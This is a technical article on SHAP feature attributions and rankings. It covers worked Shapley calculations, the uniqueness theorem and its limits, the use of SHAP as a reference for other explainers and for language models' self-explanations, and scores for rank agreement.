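# SHAP feature rankings as a reference for checking other explanation methods, and what they cost for single predictions

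## How does SHAP rank the features behind one prediction?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the inputs that produced it, following a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and the SHAP software library implements it. Sorting the shares by size gives a ranking of the inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that people typically read such explanations as ranked lists. Researchers also evaluate new explanation methods by checking how closely each method's ranking matches SHAP's for the same prediction.

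A trained model is treated here as a function that takes one row of feature values (such as an applicant's age, income and loan size) and returns one number, the prediction. For a model with several classes, the prediction is the score for one of them. An explainer is any method that gives each feature an attribution, a signed number for how much that feature contributed to the prediction. Suppose a credit model predicts a 30% risk of default for one applicant and 20% for a reference applicant. An explainer might give income an attribution of +0.15 and age one of −0.05, meaning that income raised the predicted risk by 15 percentage points and age lowered it by five.

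A SHAP ranking for one prediction is a local explanation, while a global explanation summarises many predictions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents both kinds for a model of mortality risk trained on 14,407 people from a US health survey, with 79 features each. Its global chart ranks features by the average absolute size of their SHAP values over the whole dataset, with age first and sex second. Blood protein ranks low, yet for a few people with high readings it has a very large effect on the predicted risk. The effect of the same reading can also vary between people. A systolic blood pressure of 180 added between 0.2 and 0.6 to the model's output (a logarithm of relative risk), depending mostly on the person's age.

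The SHAP software also averages absolute values. According to the documentation for its *bar plot*, a whole table of SHAP values produces a global chart of mean absolute values, and a single row produces a local chart of that row. In a theoretical paper, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) average the signed values instead. The two averages can differ a great deal. For example, a feature that adds 2 to half the predictions and subtracts 2 from the other half has a mean absolute value of 2 and a signed mean of zero. Neither average gives the ranking behind a single prediction, which has to come from that prediction's own attributions.

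### Adding features one at a time

The idea behind SHAP's attributions is easiest to see in a practice that doesn't depend on SHAP. When a bank's loss forecast changes from one year to the next, analysts often start from last year's inputs, replace one input at a time with this year's value, and rerun the forecast after each replacement. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe this procedure and its flaw. The changes in the forecast at each step always add up to the total change, but if the inputs interact, the amount credited to each one depends on the order of replacement, and usually no order is more correct than another.

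We can start from a reference input, switch the features to their actual values one by one, and record the change in the output at each step. The change recorded for a feature can likewise depend on the order of the switches. Shapley's remedy is to average that change over every possible order, and this average is the feature's Shapley value.

To write this as a formula, let N be the set of all d features. A coalition S is a subset of N whose members have their actual values while the rest count as absent. The value function v(S) is the rule that gives the model's output for that coalition. The Shapley value of feature i is then

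$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature i joins coalition S. The fraction in front is the probability that a randomly drawn order of the features has exactly the members of S before i (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). In such an order, the members of S come first, in any of |S|! arrangements, followed by i and then the other d − |S| − 1 features, in any of (d − |S| − 1)! arrangements. Multiplying these two counts and dividing by d!, the total number of orders, gives the fraction. Each coalition size therefore gets the same total weight, 1/d, however many coalitions of that size there are.

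Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total. For a model, the total is the prediction minus the output when every feature is absent.

Grouping the orders by coalition saves a lot of computation, because many orders pass through the same coalitions and a program can store each output and reuse it. With 20 features there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders but only 1,048,576 coalitions. In general, d features give 2^d coalitions, because each feature is either in or out. Calculating even one feature's value takes 2^(d−1) comparisons, which together use every coalition, so explaining fewer features doesn't reduce the number of outputs needed. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of direct calculation at around 20 features. The mortality model above has 79, which makes roughly 6 × 10^23 coalitions for each person.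 That is too many to enumerate, so getting exact values for such a model requires a shortcut that exploits its structure.

### Three features worked in full

Take the model f = 2a − 3b + 4ac and the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 1. Its output is 2 − 3 + 4 = 3. Let an absent feature take the value zero. This is the simplest version of SHAP, which Marzouk and colleagues call baseline SHAP: a single fixed input supplies all the missing values. (Filling them from real data would define a different v and could change the ranking.) With three features there are eight coalitions:

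| Features present | Calculation | Output v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 2 |
| b | −3 | −3 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 2 − 3 | −1 |
| a, c | 2 + 4 | 6 |
| b, c | −3 | −3 |
| a, b, c | 2 − 3 + 4 | 3 |

For three features, the weights are 1/3 when a feature joins the empty coalition, 1/6 when it joins a coalition of one, and 1/3 when it joins the other two. Adding feature a moves the output from 0 to 2 when no other feature is present, from −3 to −1 when only b is present, from 0 to 6 when only c is present, and from −3 to 3 when both are present. Its attribution is therefore 2/3 + 2/6 + 6/6 + 6/3 = 4.

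Feature b changes the output by −3 whenever it arrives, so its attribution is −3. Feature c adds nothing unless a is already present, in which case it adds 4. That gives 0/3 + 4/6 + 0/6 + 4/3 = 2. The three attributions, 4, −3 and 2, sum to 3, the model's output. (They sum to the output itself only because the all-zero baseline happens to give an output of zero.)

Going through the six orders one at a time leads to the same numbers, and shows what the averaging is for:

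| Order of adding | Change from a | Change from b | Change from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| a, c, b | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| b, a, c | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| b, c, a | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | −3 | 2 |

Two analysts explaining the same prediction of the same model could rank the features in opposite orders. One who added a before c would rank them c, b, a by size of effect, while one who added c before a would rank them a, b, c.

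The disagreement comes entirely from the term 4ac. It is worth 4 when both features are present and nothing otherwise, so in any order, the feature added second gets the full 4. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so each gets 2 on average. Feature a also gets 2 from its own term, while c gets only its half of the shared term. Sarpong and Commey work through the simpler case of x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), again with a zero baseline, where each feature gets one half. For terms of any size, Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, write the Shapley value as a sum in which each interaction is divided evenly among the features in it. A term 6abc would give 2 to each of the three.

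The Shapley rule splits the term 4ac evenly because a and c are interchangeable within it. The separate term 2a does not affect the split, though one could argue that a deserves more of the joint term because it also does something on its own in this model and c does not. There is a little evidence that people share the intuition behind the even split. Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 people to divide the blame for a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache, using very simple models. In one, fever and cough added 2 points each, plus another 6 if both were present. The Shapley-based explainers matched the participants' consensus in all 12 cases tested. Only two features affected the score in these models, however, so it would be a stretch to conclude much about models with dozens.

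### Absolute order and signed order

Going from attributions to a ranking takes one more choice, whether to sort by absolute size or by signed value. The example comes out differently each way:

| Rank | Absolute order | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (4) | a (4) |
| 2 | b (−3) | c (2) |
| 3 | c (2) | b (−3) |

Features are usually ranked by the absolute size of their SHAP values. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) states that the absolute value indicates importance and the sign indicates direction. SHAP's waterfall plot, which displays a single prediction, sorts features by magnitude, as does the corresponding plot in shapiq, another library for Shapley-based explanations. From here on, "SHAP ranking" means this absolute order unless stated otherwise.

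The absolute order shows which features moved this output the most in either direction, which is what a rejected loan applicant wants to know when asking what mattered in the decision. The signed order starts with the features that pushed the output up the most and ends with those that pushed it down the most. Feature b is correctly placed second in the absolute order and last in the signed order.

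How a ranking should be tested also depends on whether it uses signed or absolute order. In one family of tests, called "keep positive", Lundberg and colleagues scored explainers by keeping only the features with the most positive attributions, masking the others, and checking how high the output stayed. In the example, keeping only the top two features in signed order, a and c, gives 6, the highest output of any coalition, while keeping only the top two in absolute order, a and b, gives −1. The absolute order isn't wrong, because it was never meant to find features that raise the output. For their "keep absolute" tests, the researchers therefore measured the model's accuracy instead.

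In a two-class model, explaining the probability of rejection instead of the probability of approval flips the sign of every attribution. This reverses the signed order but leaves the absolute order unchanged, so anyone comparing signed rankings has to specify which output is being explained.

Ties also need a rule. Changing the model slightly, to 2a − 3b + 2ac, makes the attributions 3, −3 and 1, so a and b tie in the absolute order but not in the signed one. Ties at zero are likely to be more common in practice, because under a fixed baseline every feature that the model never uses gets an attribution of exactly zero. One option is to give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy, so that a and b would both have rank 1.5. Software often leaves the order to its sorting routine, which is less principled. Hwang, Lee and colleagues document that in their own experiments, some calculations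 sort the absolute values in ascending order and read the result from the end, others sort the negated values, and the check for a single top feature takes the tied feature with the lowest index. The same two tied features can therefore appear in different orders in different parts of one study. This hardly matters when ties are rare, but when many features are unused, two explainers could appear to agree or disagree about the bottom of the list, where the features have no real order.

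Before ranking features, an analyst has to decide what counts as one feature. Models often receive a category such as race as several yes-or-no columns, one per group, and SHAP run on those columns gives each its own attribution. A feature with a large total effect can then appear as several middling entries. Hwang, Bell and colleagues added up the columns' attributions to get one figure for race. The 2026 study by Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP on the original features and left the conversion into columns inside the model, which also avoids impossible coalitions, such as one that puts a person in two mutually exclusive groups. Both approaches rank features a reader would recognise, but two rankings are comparable only if they rank the same features.

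### What sorting throws away

The list "a, b, c" contains much less information than the attributions 4, −3 and 2. Ranking by absolute value drops the signs, so a reader cannot tell that b lowered the output. Ranking by either absolute or signed value drops the sizes of the gaps. In absolute order, attributions of 40, −0.3 and 0.2 produce the same list, though a accounts for nearly everything. A small error can swap b and c, but only a very large one can move a out of first place. Attributions of 4, −3.99 and 3.98 also produce this list, but the order means little because a small error can put any of the three features first. A reader also cannot add up a ranking and check the sum against the model's output. Charts lose less than lists because they show the bars, although SHAP's waterfall plot by default shows at most ten entries and groups the smallest features together when there are more.

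SHAP attributions lose information about interactions even before they are sorted. The model 4a − 3b + 2c has no interaction, yet for the input (1, 1, 1) it gets the same attributions and ranking as the worked example. When only c is present, this model returns 2, while the one in the worked example returns 0. Enouen and Liu criticize SHAP in general for obscuring interactions between features. Lundberg and colleagues partly address this with SHAP interaction values, a table with one entry for each feature alone and one for each ordered pair. In the worked example, the entries for a, b and c alone are 2, −3 and 0, and the interaction of a with c appears as two entries of 2. The table distinguishes the two models, but it does not rank the features.

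## Why are other explanation methods checked against SHAP?

Researchers compare other explainers with SHAP mainly because they rarely have a correct explanation to use instead. They can check a prediction against what later happened, but there is usually no such record for an explanation. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and noted that establishing the correct explanation would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which the explainer is meant to supply.

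Other ways around the problem have their own weaknesses. One is to ask people whether an explanation looks right. But an expert may reject a correct explanation, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out, for instance because the model relies on something no person would expect. Another is to delete the supposedly important features, retrain the model and see whether its accuracy falls. This test fails when a remaining feature carries the same information as a deleted one. The retrained model is then just as accurate, which wrongly suggests that the original model wasn't using the deleted feature.

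A third way is to build a dataset in which the right answer is known in advance, but this is difficult. In one dataset of dog and bird photos, the background always matched the animal, and the dataset's makers held that a correct explanation should point only to the background. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reports that a model trained on these photos could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so an explanation that pointed to the animal was not necessarily wrong.

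The remaining option is to compare a method with an explainer that people already trust. Dembinsky and colleagues list 19 publications that compare explainers with one another. Five of them use SHAP as the reference, which Dembinsky and colleagues attribute to its "solid theoretical grounding". Seven others have no fixed reference and treat agreement among several methods as a good sign.

### Three properties and a uniqueness result

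The theoretical grounding is largely a theorem in the 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee. It concerns explanations that consist of a constant plus one number for each feature present:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods had this form. They included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered versions of one input, and DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from a reference input backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee asked which explanations of this form have three properties.

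Local accuracy means that the constant and the attributions add up to the model's output for the input in question, as they did in the worked example above. Missingness means that a feature absent from that input gets an attribution of zero. This is close to housekeeping, and all six methods satisfied it. (Some later papers use the name for a stronger condition. In Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, it means that a feature which never changes the output gets zero.)

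Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in a second model as in the first, its attribution must not be lower in the second. Suppose the term 4ac in the worked example becomes 6ac. Feature c now adds 6 instead of 4 when a is present and still adds nothing otherwise, so its attribution must not fall, and it rises from 2 to 3.

According to the theorem, only the Shapley value has all three properties. LIME as originally designed uses weights chosen by rule of thumb, so it can violate local accuracy, consistency or both. DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy but not consistency. Lundberg and Lee took this as a strong reason for every method of this form to use Shapley values.

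Taken literally, the three properties don't quite single out the Shapley value. Always adding features in the order a, b, c also satisfies all three for any model, and it gives attributions of 2, −3 and 4 in the worked example. To exclude this rule, one must also require symmetry, the condition that two features which make the same difference to every coalition get the same attribution. The older theorem behind the result, by the economist Peyton Young, includes symmetry as a separate condition, but Lundberg and Lee argued that it was redundant. This hardly affects the case for SHAP in practice, since few people would defend an arbitrary fixed order.

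A more important limit is that the theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", which means the value function is already fixed. The theorem specifies how to divide the differences between coalitions, but not what the model's output is when a feature is absent, and each choice of that output leads to its own unique set of Shapley values. In the worked example, an absent b takes the value 0. If it took the value 0.9 instead, b's attribution would shrink from −3 to −0.3 and b would drop from second place to last, though both rankings satisfy the theorem.

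*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes this point about several methods that use the Shapley value for the same task. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), by Chen, Covert and colleagues, compares 24 algorithms and sorts them by how each removes features and how it keeps the calculation manageable. The uniqueness result is therefore a good reason to prefer Shapley values over other ways of dividing the same differences, but it doesn't help in choosing a value function.

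### The comparison with human intuition

Lundberg and Lee also tested SHAP against people's explanations, assuming that a good explanation should match those of people who understand the model. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to divide the output of a very simple model among its inputs.

Thirty people saw a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both and 0 otherwise. The patient had both, so there were 2 points to divide between the symptoms. Whichever symptom comes first adds 5 and the other then subtracts 3, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average of the two, which is 1. Another 52 people read a story about three men who got 5, 4 and 0 questions right and were paid $5 in total, $1 for each question the best of them got right. The best man adds $5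 if he comes before the second-best and $1 if he comes after, which averages to $3. The second-best gets $2 and the third gets nothing.

People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods. This is evidence that the Shapley rule seems fair to people who aren't mathematicians, but it is fairly weak. The paper compares each method with the most common answer in each group, which hides how many people answered differently. Only two inputs mattered in each story, as in the 33-person study described earlier. The task was also to share out credit, which is what the Shapley value was invented for, and people may want something else from an explanation of a loan decision.

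### Measuring error and comparing different aims

If a method is meant to estimate Shapley values, its score against SHAP measures its error. If it has another aim, a low score may only mean that the two methods measure different things.

ViaSHAP, proposed by Alkhatib and colleagues, is a clear example of the first use. It is a neural network that produces one number per feature and adds these numbers to make its prediction. Training penalises the network for wrong predictions and for numbers that don't match how its output changes when features are switched to a baseline. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a network that minimised the second penalty perfectly would produce exact Shapley values. Real training falls short of that, so the remaining question is how far the network's numbers are from the exact values.

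To find out, the researchers estimated Shapley values separately with an unbiased version of KernelSHAP, which works for any model by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for many coalitions. They ran it on the same networks, for 25 public datasets, until its estimates settled. They compared the two sets of attributions using three measures, including Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the features.

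The similarity between ViaSHAP's values and KernelSHAP's was generally high. KernelSHAP's early estimates differed markedly from ViaSHAP's values but moved towards them as it sampled more coalitions. If the researchers had stopped it early, they would have attributed KernelSHAP's error to ViaSHAP. Four versions of ViaSHAP did not differ significantly by cosine similarity, which compares the attributions themselves, but by rank correlation the version with a small conventional network did significantly worse than the other three. The version that did best by rank correlation was also significantly closer to KernelSHAP than FastSHAP was. FastSHAP is an earlier method that trains a separate network to predict Shapley values for a model that has already been trained.

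This kind of comparison is useful for improving an estimator. Alkhatib and colleagues found that a heavier penalty on the Shapley part of the training made the attributions more accurate without hurting the predictions, until the penalty became extreme. Using SHAP as the reference needs no further justification here, because both methods estimate the same quantity for the same model. But the comparison can't show that Shapley values are worth estimating. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that attributions can be accurate in the Shapley sense without capturing causal reasoning.

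The second use is harder to interpret. Some explainers report a model's gradient, meaning how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. In the worked example, f = 2a − 3b + 4ac at the input (1, 1, 1), the gradient is 6 for a, −3 for b and 4 for c, which ranks the features a, c, b. The SHAP ranking is a, b, c. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient shows which feature would move the output fastest from its current value, while SHAP divides the output's difference from the baseline among the features. Scoring the gradient lower for differing from SHAP would make sense only if it was meant to measure the same thing.

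So a researcher who uses SHAP to check a different kind of method has to argue that both should measure the same thing about the same output, and that SHAP measures it more reliably. *Position* (2024), an essay on the purposes of explainable AI, goes further and calls it an illusion that there is one true explanation every method should approximate. That seems too strong as a general rule, since there is clearly a right answer for ViaSHAP, but it is a fair warning about using SHAP to check different kinds of methods.

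Some papers limit what they conclude from agreement with SHAP. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) presents a way of calculating feature contributions and compares its global rankings with those of three SHAP explainers on five datasets. The average correlations were 0.91, 0.93 and 0.93. The paper states that these figures do not establish that the local attributions are equivalent or that either method is accurate.

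High agreement with SHAP can also result from the choice of model. For the linear model in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), two other attribution methods are mathematically identical to SHAP. A perfect score on such a model is therefore guaranteed and doesn't show how the methods would compare on a more complicated one.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

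People who use explainers at work also tend to side with SHAP when methods conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different explainers were not directly comparable. They looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs, which is a practical reason for comparing explainers by their rankings.

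A separate online study tested how people choose between explanations that disagree. The paper's description of the study counts 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, but its list of contributions gives the number as 24. The researchers had trained a neural network to predict whether COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, would rate a defendant as high-risk. Each participant saw charts of five pairs of explanations of the network's predictions, each pair from two of six explainers. The charts showed all seven features. Participants said how far the two explanations agreed and, if they saw any disagreement, which one they would rely on, with "it depends" as an option.

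When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. The least popular method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, got 7.0%. The researchers grouped the reasons people gave for all their choices:

| Reason for preferring an explanation | Share |
|---|---|
| The method is better because of its theory or publication date | 33% |
| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% |
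| LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data | 23% |

These shares combine the reasons given for all six explainers, so they don't show how many people picked KernelSHAP for its theory. Still, the first and third reasons concern a method's reputation, and participants could give them without looking at the charts. One participant noted that SHAP was more commonly used than gradients for tabular data. The study used a single tabular dataset, which probably favoured SHAP, and the researchers had no correct explanation to judge the choices against. The 66.7% is therefore best read as a measure of trust, whether or not that trust was deserved. If researchers choose SHAP as a reference for similar reasons, its popularity adds nothing to the theoretical case for it.

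### Checking language models' accounts of themselves

A language model can be asked which features affect its predictions, and researchers have begun to check the answers against SHAP. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, using four open models on three financial tasks: predicting company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of a financial licence. The models had no training on these tasks. They received one row of data at a time, as text, and returned a probability.

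The researchers used a separate prompt for each feature to ask whether its impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. They then estimated SHAP values for 250 rows per task and calculated the correlation between each feature's values and its SHAP values. A correlation above 0.1 counted as a positive impact, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. The comparison covered 47 numerical features. The percentages in the table are averages over the three tasks, and the counts in brackets are the total number of features for which the answer matched the SHAP-based impact.

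| Model | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, answer with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% (23) | 57.2% (27) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% (21) | 47.2% (21) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% (11) | 29.4% (14) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 28.9% (14) | 37.2% (16) |

The paper puts the chance level at 33%, since there are three possible answers. Random guessing would match about 16 of the 47 features, give or take three. Gemma did clearly better than chance when it also gave a reason, Llama perhaps did, and the other two did not. AlMarri and colleagues describe the benefit of asking for a reason as moderate but consistent. But Llama's total stayed at 21, and its average rose only because the gains came in the task with the fewest features. All four models have nine billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

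The comparison covers directions of effect across a dataset, not local rankings. A model could get every direction right without identifying which feature mattered most for a given applicant. A feature that came first in many individual SHAP rankings could also count as neutral, because the correlation may be close to zero if both very low and very high values of the feature raise the predicted risk.

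The wording of the question may also cause some of the disagreement. A model asked what impact a feature will have "on the classification task" could answer "positive" to mean that the feature is useful, whereas a "positive" SHAP label means that higher values raise the predicted probability. The researchers' own explanation is that the models respond to associations of words in the feature names, such as "profit". They suggest replacing the names with neutral labels, which would help test their explanation.

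*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of loan defaults by the same group, calls SHAP an "audit baseline" and treats the models' own explanations as unverified claims. Three models all generated explanations in which a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. For one of them, Gemma-2-9B, the SHAP values showed the opposite effect at high ratios. A mismatch like this is a good reason to test the claim without relying on SHAP, for example by changing the ratio in the prompt and measuring how the predicted probability changes.

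Other work compares explanations one response at a time. CC-SHAP (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) measures how well the attributions for a language model's answer match those for its explanation of that answer. According to *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), this was feasible for only about 100 examples. That paper scaled the comparison to tens of thousands by using LIME instead of SHAP, which is faster but somewhat less precise.

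### Can one explainer vouch for another?

If two explainers share an assumption, they can agree and both be wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues credit Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, with the objection that checking one method with another may pass on shared biases and is weak evidence of correctness. Some experimental evidence supports this concern. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) cites work by Adebayo and colleagues in which several methods produced similar explanations that were all unreliable.

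The paper by Kumar and colleagues is mostly about whether Shapley values are a good measure of importance. This is relevant to the objection because a method that scores well against the reference may share any faults the reference has.

Their first argument is that both common ways of filling in absent features have problems. One way draws the missing values from their distribution given the features present. A feature that the model doesn't use can then receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model does use, and exact calculation requires a separate distribution for each of the 2^d coalitions. The other way draws the missing values without regard to the features present, which creates impossible rows. If a dataset's third column is always the product of the first two, the explainer will give the model rows where it isn't. The model wasn't trained on such rows, yet its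 behaviour on them affects the explanation.

Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real rows but not on the artificial rows KernelSHAP uses, so KernelSHAP misses the discrimination. LIME also relies on altered inputs, and Krishna and colleagues note that it is open to the same kind of attack. An auditor who checked LIME against KernelSHAP on such a model could find that they agree closely on a harmless-looking ranking because they share this weakness.

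A second argument concerns models that multiply features. If a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, and their values are 2 and 3, the output is 6. With only one feature known, the expected output is zero, so the whole 6 comes from the interaction and SHAP gives each feature half, as with the term 4ac. Values of 0.1 and 60 would also get 3 each. Kumar and colleagues consider this uninformative for anyone who wants to know which change would move the output most. A defender of SHAP could reply that an even split is right because neither feature achieves anything without the other, so the disagreement is again about what the explanation is for.

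SHAP's treatment of redundant features is harder to defend. Suppose the dataset also contains an exact copy of the second feature, and the explainer fills in absent features in the first way, respecting correlations. The attributions change from 3 and 3 to 4, 1 and 1. The predictions are the same, but the first feature now ranks above the second, with which it was tied. The two copies together receive only 2, down from the 3 that the second feature received alone. One proposed remedy is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, which means giving up symmetry. Kumar and colleagues object that the results then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

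Finally, they argue that Shapley values don't suit what people want from explanations. For example, if a score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x averages 0 with a variance of 1, the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 gets a score of 2, so the attribution of x is +2. That person might conclude that a higher x would help, but any change from 1 lowers the score. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In another study they cite, Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

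## How is another method's ranking compared with SHAP's?

A comparison needs two rankings of the same features for the same prediction, and a score for how closely they match. The second ranking here comes from leave-one-out, one of the simplest explainers, which removes one feature at a time from the full input and records how much the output changes. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Jain and Wallace introduced the practice in 2019 of evaluating explanations by how well they agree. They compared a language model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, with leave-one-out and a gradient method, and found only weak correlations.

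The worked example uses f = 2a − 3b + 4ac with all three features set to 1, which gives an output of 3. Setting a to zero changes the output to −3, so a is credited with 6. Setting only b to zero changes it to 6, so b is credited with −3. Setting only c to zero changes it to −1, so c is credited with 4.

| Feature | SHAP attribution | SHAP rank | Removal attribution | Removal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
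| a | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| b | −3 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The disagreement over b and c comes from the term 4ac. Removing either a or c eliminates the whole term, so the removal method attributes the full 4 to each of them, while SHAP attributes 2 to each. The removal attributions therefore add up to 7 instead of 3. Removal measures only the change a feature makes when it is added last, while SHAP averages the change over all orders of adding features.

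Neither method has misread the model. Someone who wants to know what would happen to the output without c needs removal's answer, a drop of 4, and SHAP's 2 would mislead them. Someone who wants shares that add up to the prediction needs SHAP's. (The removal attributions also equal the gradient given earlier for this model, but only because the output is a straight line in each feature taken alone and each feature moves by exactly 1.)

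### Eight scores for one pair of rankings

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what they regarded as disagreement. Of these, 21 named a different set of top features, 19 named different signs, and 18 named a different order among the top features. Sixteen also looked at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. The researchers turned these answers into the first six scores in the table below. The last two scores in the table, Kendall's correlation and rank-biased overlap, are also common in this literature.

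| Score | What it measures | Top 2 | All 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both top-k lists | 1/2 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same rank | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 1/2 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both with the same rank and sign | 1/2 | 1/3 |
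| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings | | 2/3 |
| Spearman's correlation | Closeness of the two ranks of each feature | | 0.5 |
| Kendall's correlation | Pairs in the same order minus pairs in opposite order, as a share of all pairs | | 1/3 |
| Rank-biased overlap | Overlap of the two lists at every depth, with more weight on the top | | 0.875 |

Spearman's correlation, for d features without ties, is

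$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where δᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. Here the differences are 0, 1 and 1, which gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Kendall's correlation is (C − D)/(C + D), where C counts the pairs in the same order and D the pairs in opposite order. The rankings agree on a over b and on a over c, and disagree on b and c, so the result is (2 − 1)/3. Without ties, Kendall's correlation is always twice the pairwise agreement minus 1, so reporting both adds nothing. Kendall's also tends to come out lower than Spearman's for the same rankings, as *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) notes, so figures from papers that use different coefficients aren't directly comparable.

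Rank-biased overlap is popular for comparing search engines. With Aⱼ as the share of features common to the top j of both lists, it is

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{j \ge 1} p^{\,j-1} A_j$$

The analyst chooses p between 0 and 1, and a lower p puts more weight on the top ranks. In the example, the overlap is 1 at depth one, 1/2 at depth two and 1 from depth three on. The score is 0.875 with p = 0.5 and 0.955 with p = 0.9.

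Feature agreement ignores order within the top k, so "a, b" and "b, a" match perfectly. Sign agreement ignores order as well. Rank agreement accounts for order, but it counts a feature that is one position off as a complete miss. If one explainer ranks four features a, b, c, d and another ranks them d, a, b, c, rank agreement is zero, though both put a before b and b before c. Signed rank agreement has the same limitation.

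*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) points out that swapping the first two features lowers the correlations and pairwise agreement exactly as much as swapping the last two, though the first swap usually matters more. Rank-biased overlap penalizes the first swap more. If removal had swapped a and b instead of b and c, rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5 would have been 0.5 rather than 0.875, while Spearman's and Kendall's correlations would have stayed the same. However, rank-biased overlap ignores signs, and its value depends heavily on p.

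The choice between absolute and signed order can matter more than the choice of score. In signed order, both explainers rank the features a, c, b, so every correlation becomes 1, even though the attributions haven't changed.

### Long tails, ties, chance and the choice of k

Many models have a few features that matter and a long tail of features that hardly do. If two explainers agree perfectly on the top three of 20 features but order the other 17 at random, Kendall's correlation averages only 0.28 and Spearman's 0.39, because 136 of the 190 pairs of features lie entirely within the tail. These correlations can also overstate agreement. If the model never uses the 17 features and the software lists them in column order for both explainers, the tails match perfectly. Kendall's correlation is then 0.97 even if the explainers rank the three features that matter in opposite orders.

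*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) shows a real case from a sentence sentiment classifier. The explainers highlighted roughly the same words in one example, but the average Kendall's correlation between them was 0.01. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) adds that near-ties at the top also make rankings unstable, and recommends Pearson's correlation, which uses the attributions themselves. It seems right that a tiny change in the attributions should cause only a tiny change in the score, though higher agreement is a poor argument for a measure. However, a few large values can dominate Pearson's correlation. In the worked example it is 0.998 for the signed attributions and 0.65 for their absolute sizes.

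How a score treats exact ties can decide the result. In the earlier variant 2a − 3b + 2ac, SHAP ties a and b ahead of c, while removal gives a, b and c the values 4, −3 and 2. The two methods agree on both pairs that involve c. Ignoring the tied pair gives a Kendall's correlation of 1, and counting it as neutral gives 2/3. A stricter version in *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) counts a tie in only one ranking as a disagreement, which gives 1/3. Ties also affect rank-biased overlap. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi, 2024) shows that scores which handle ties properly can differ substantially from those that break them arbitrarily.

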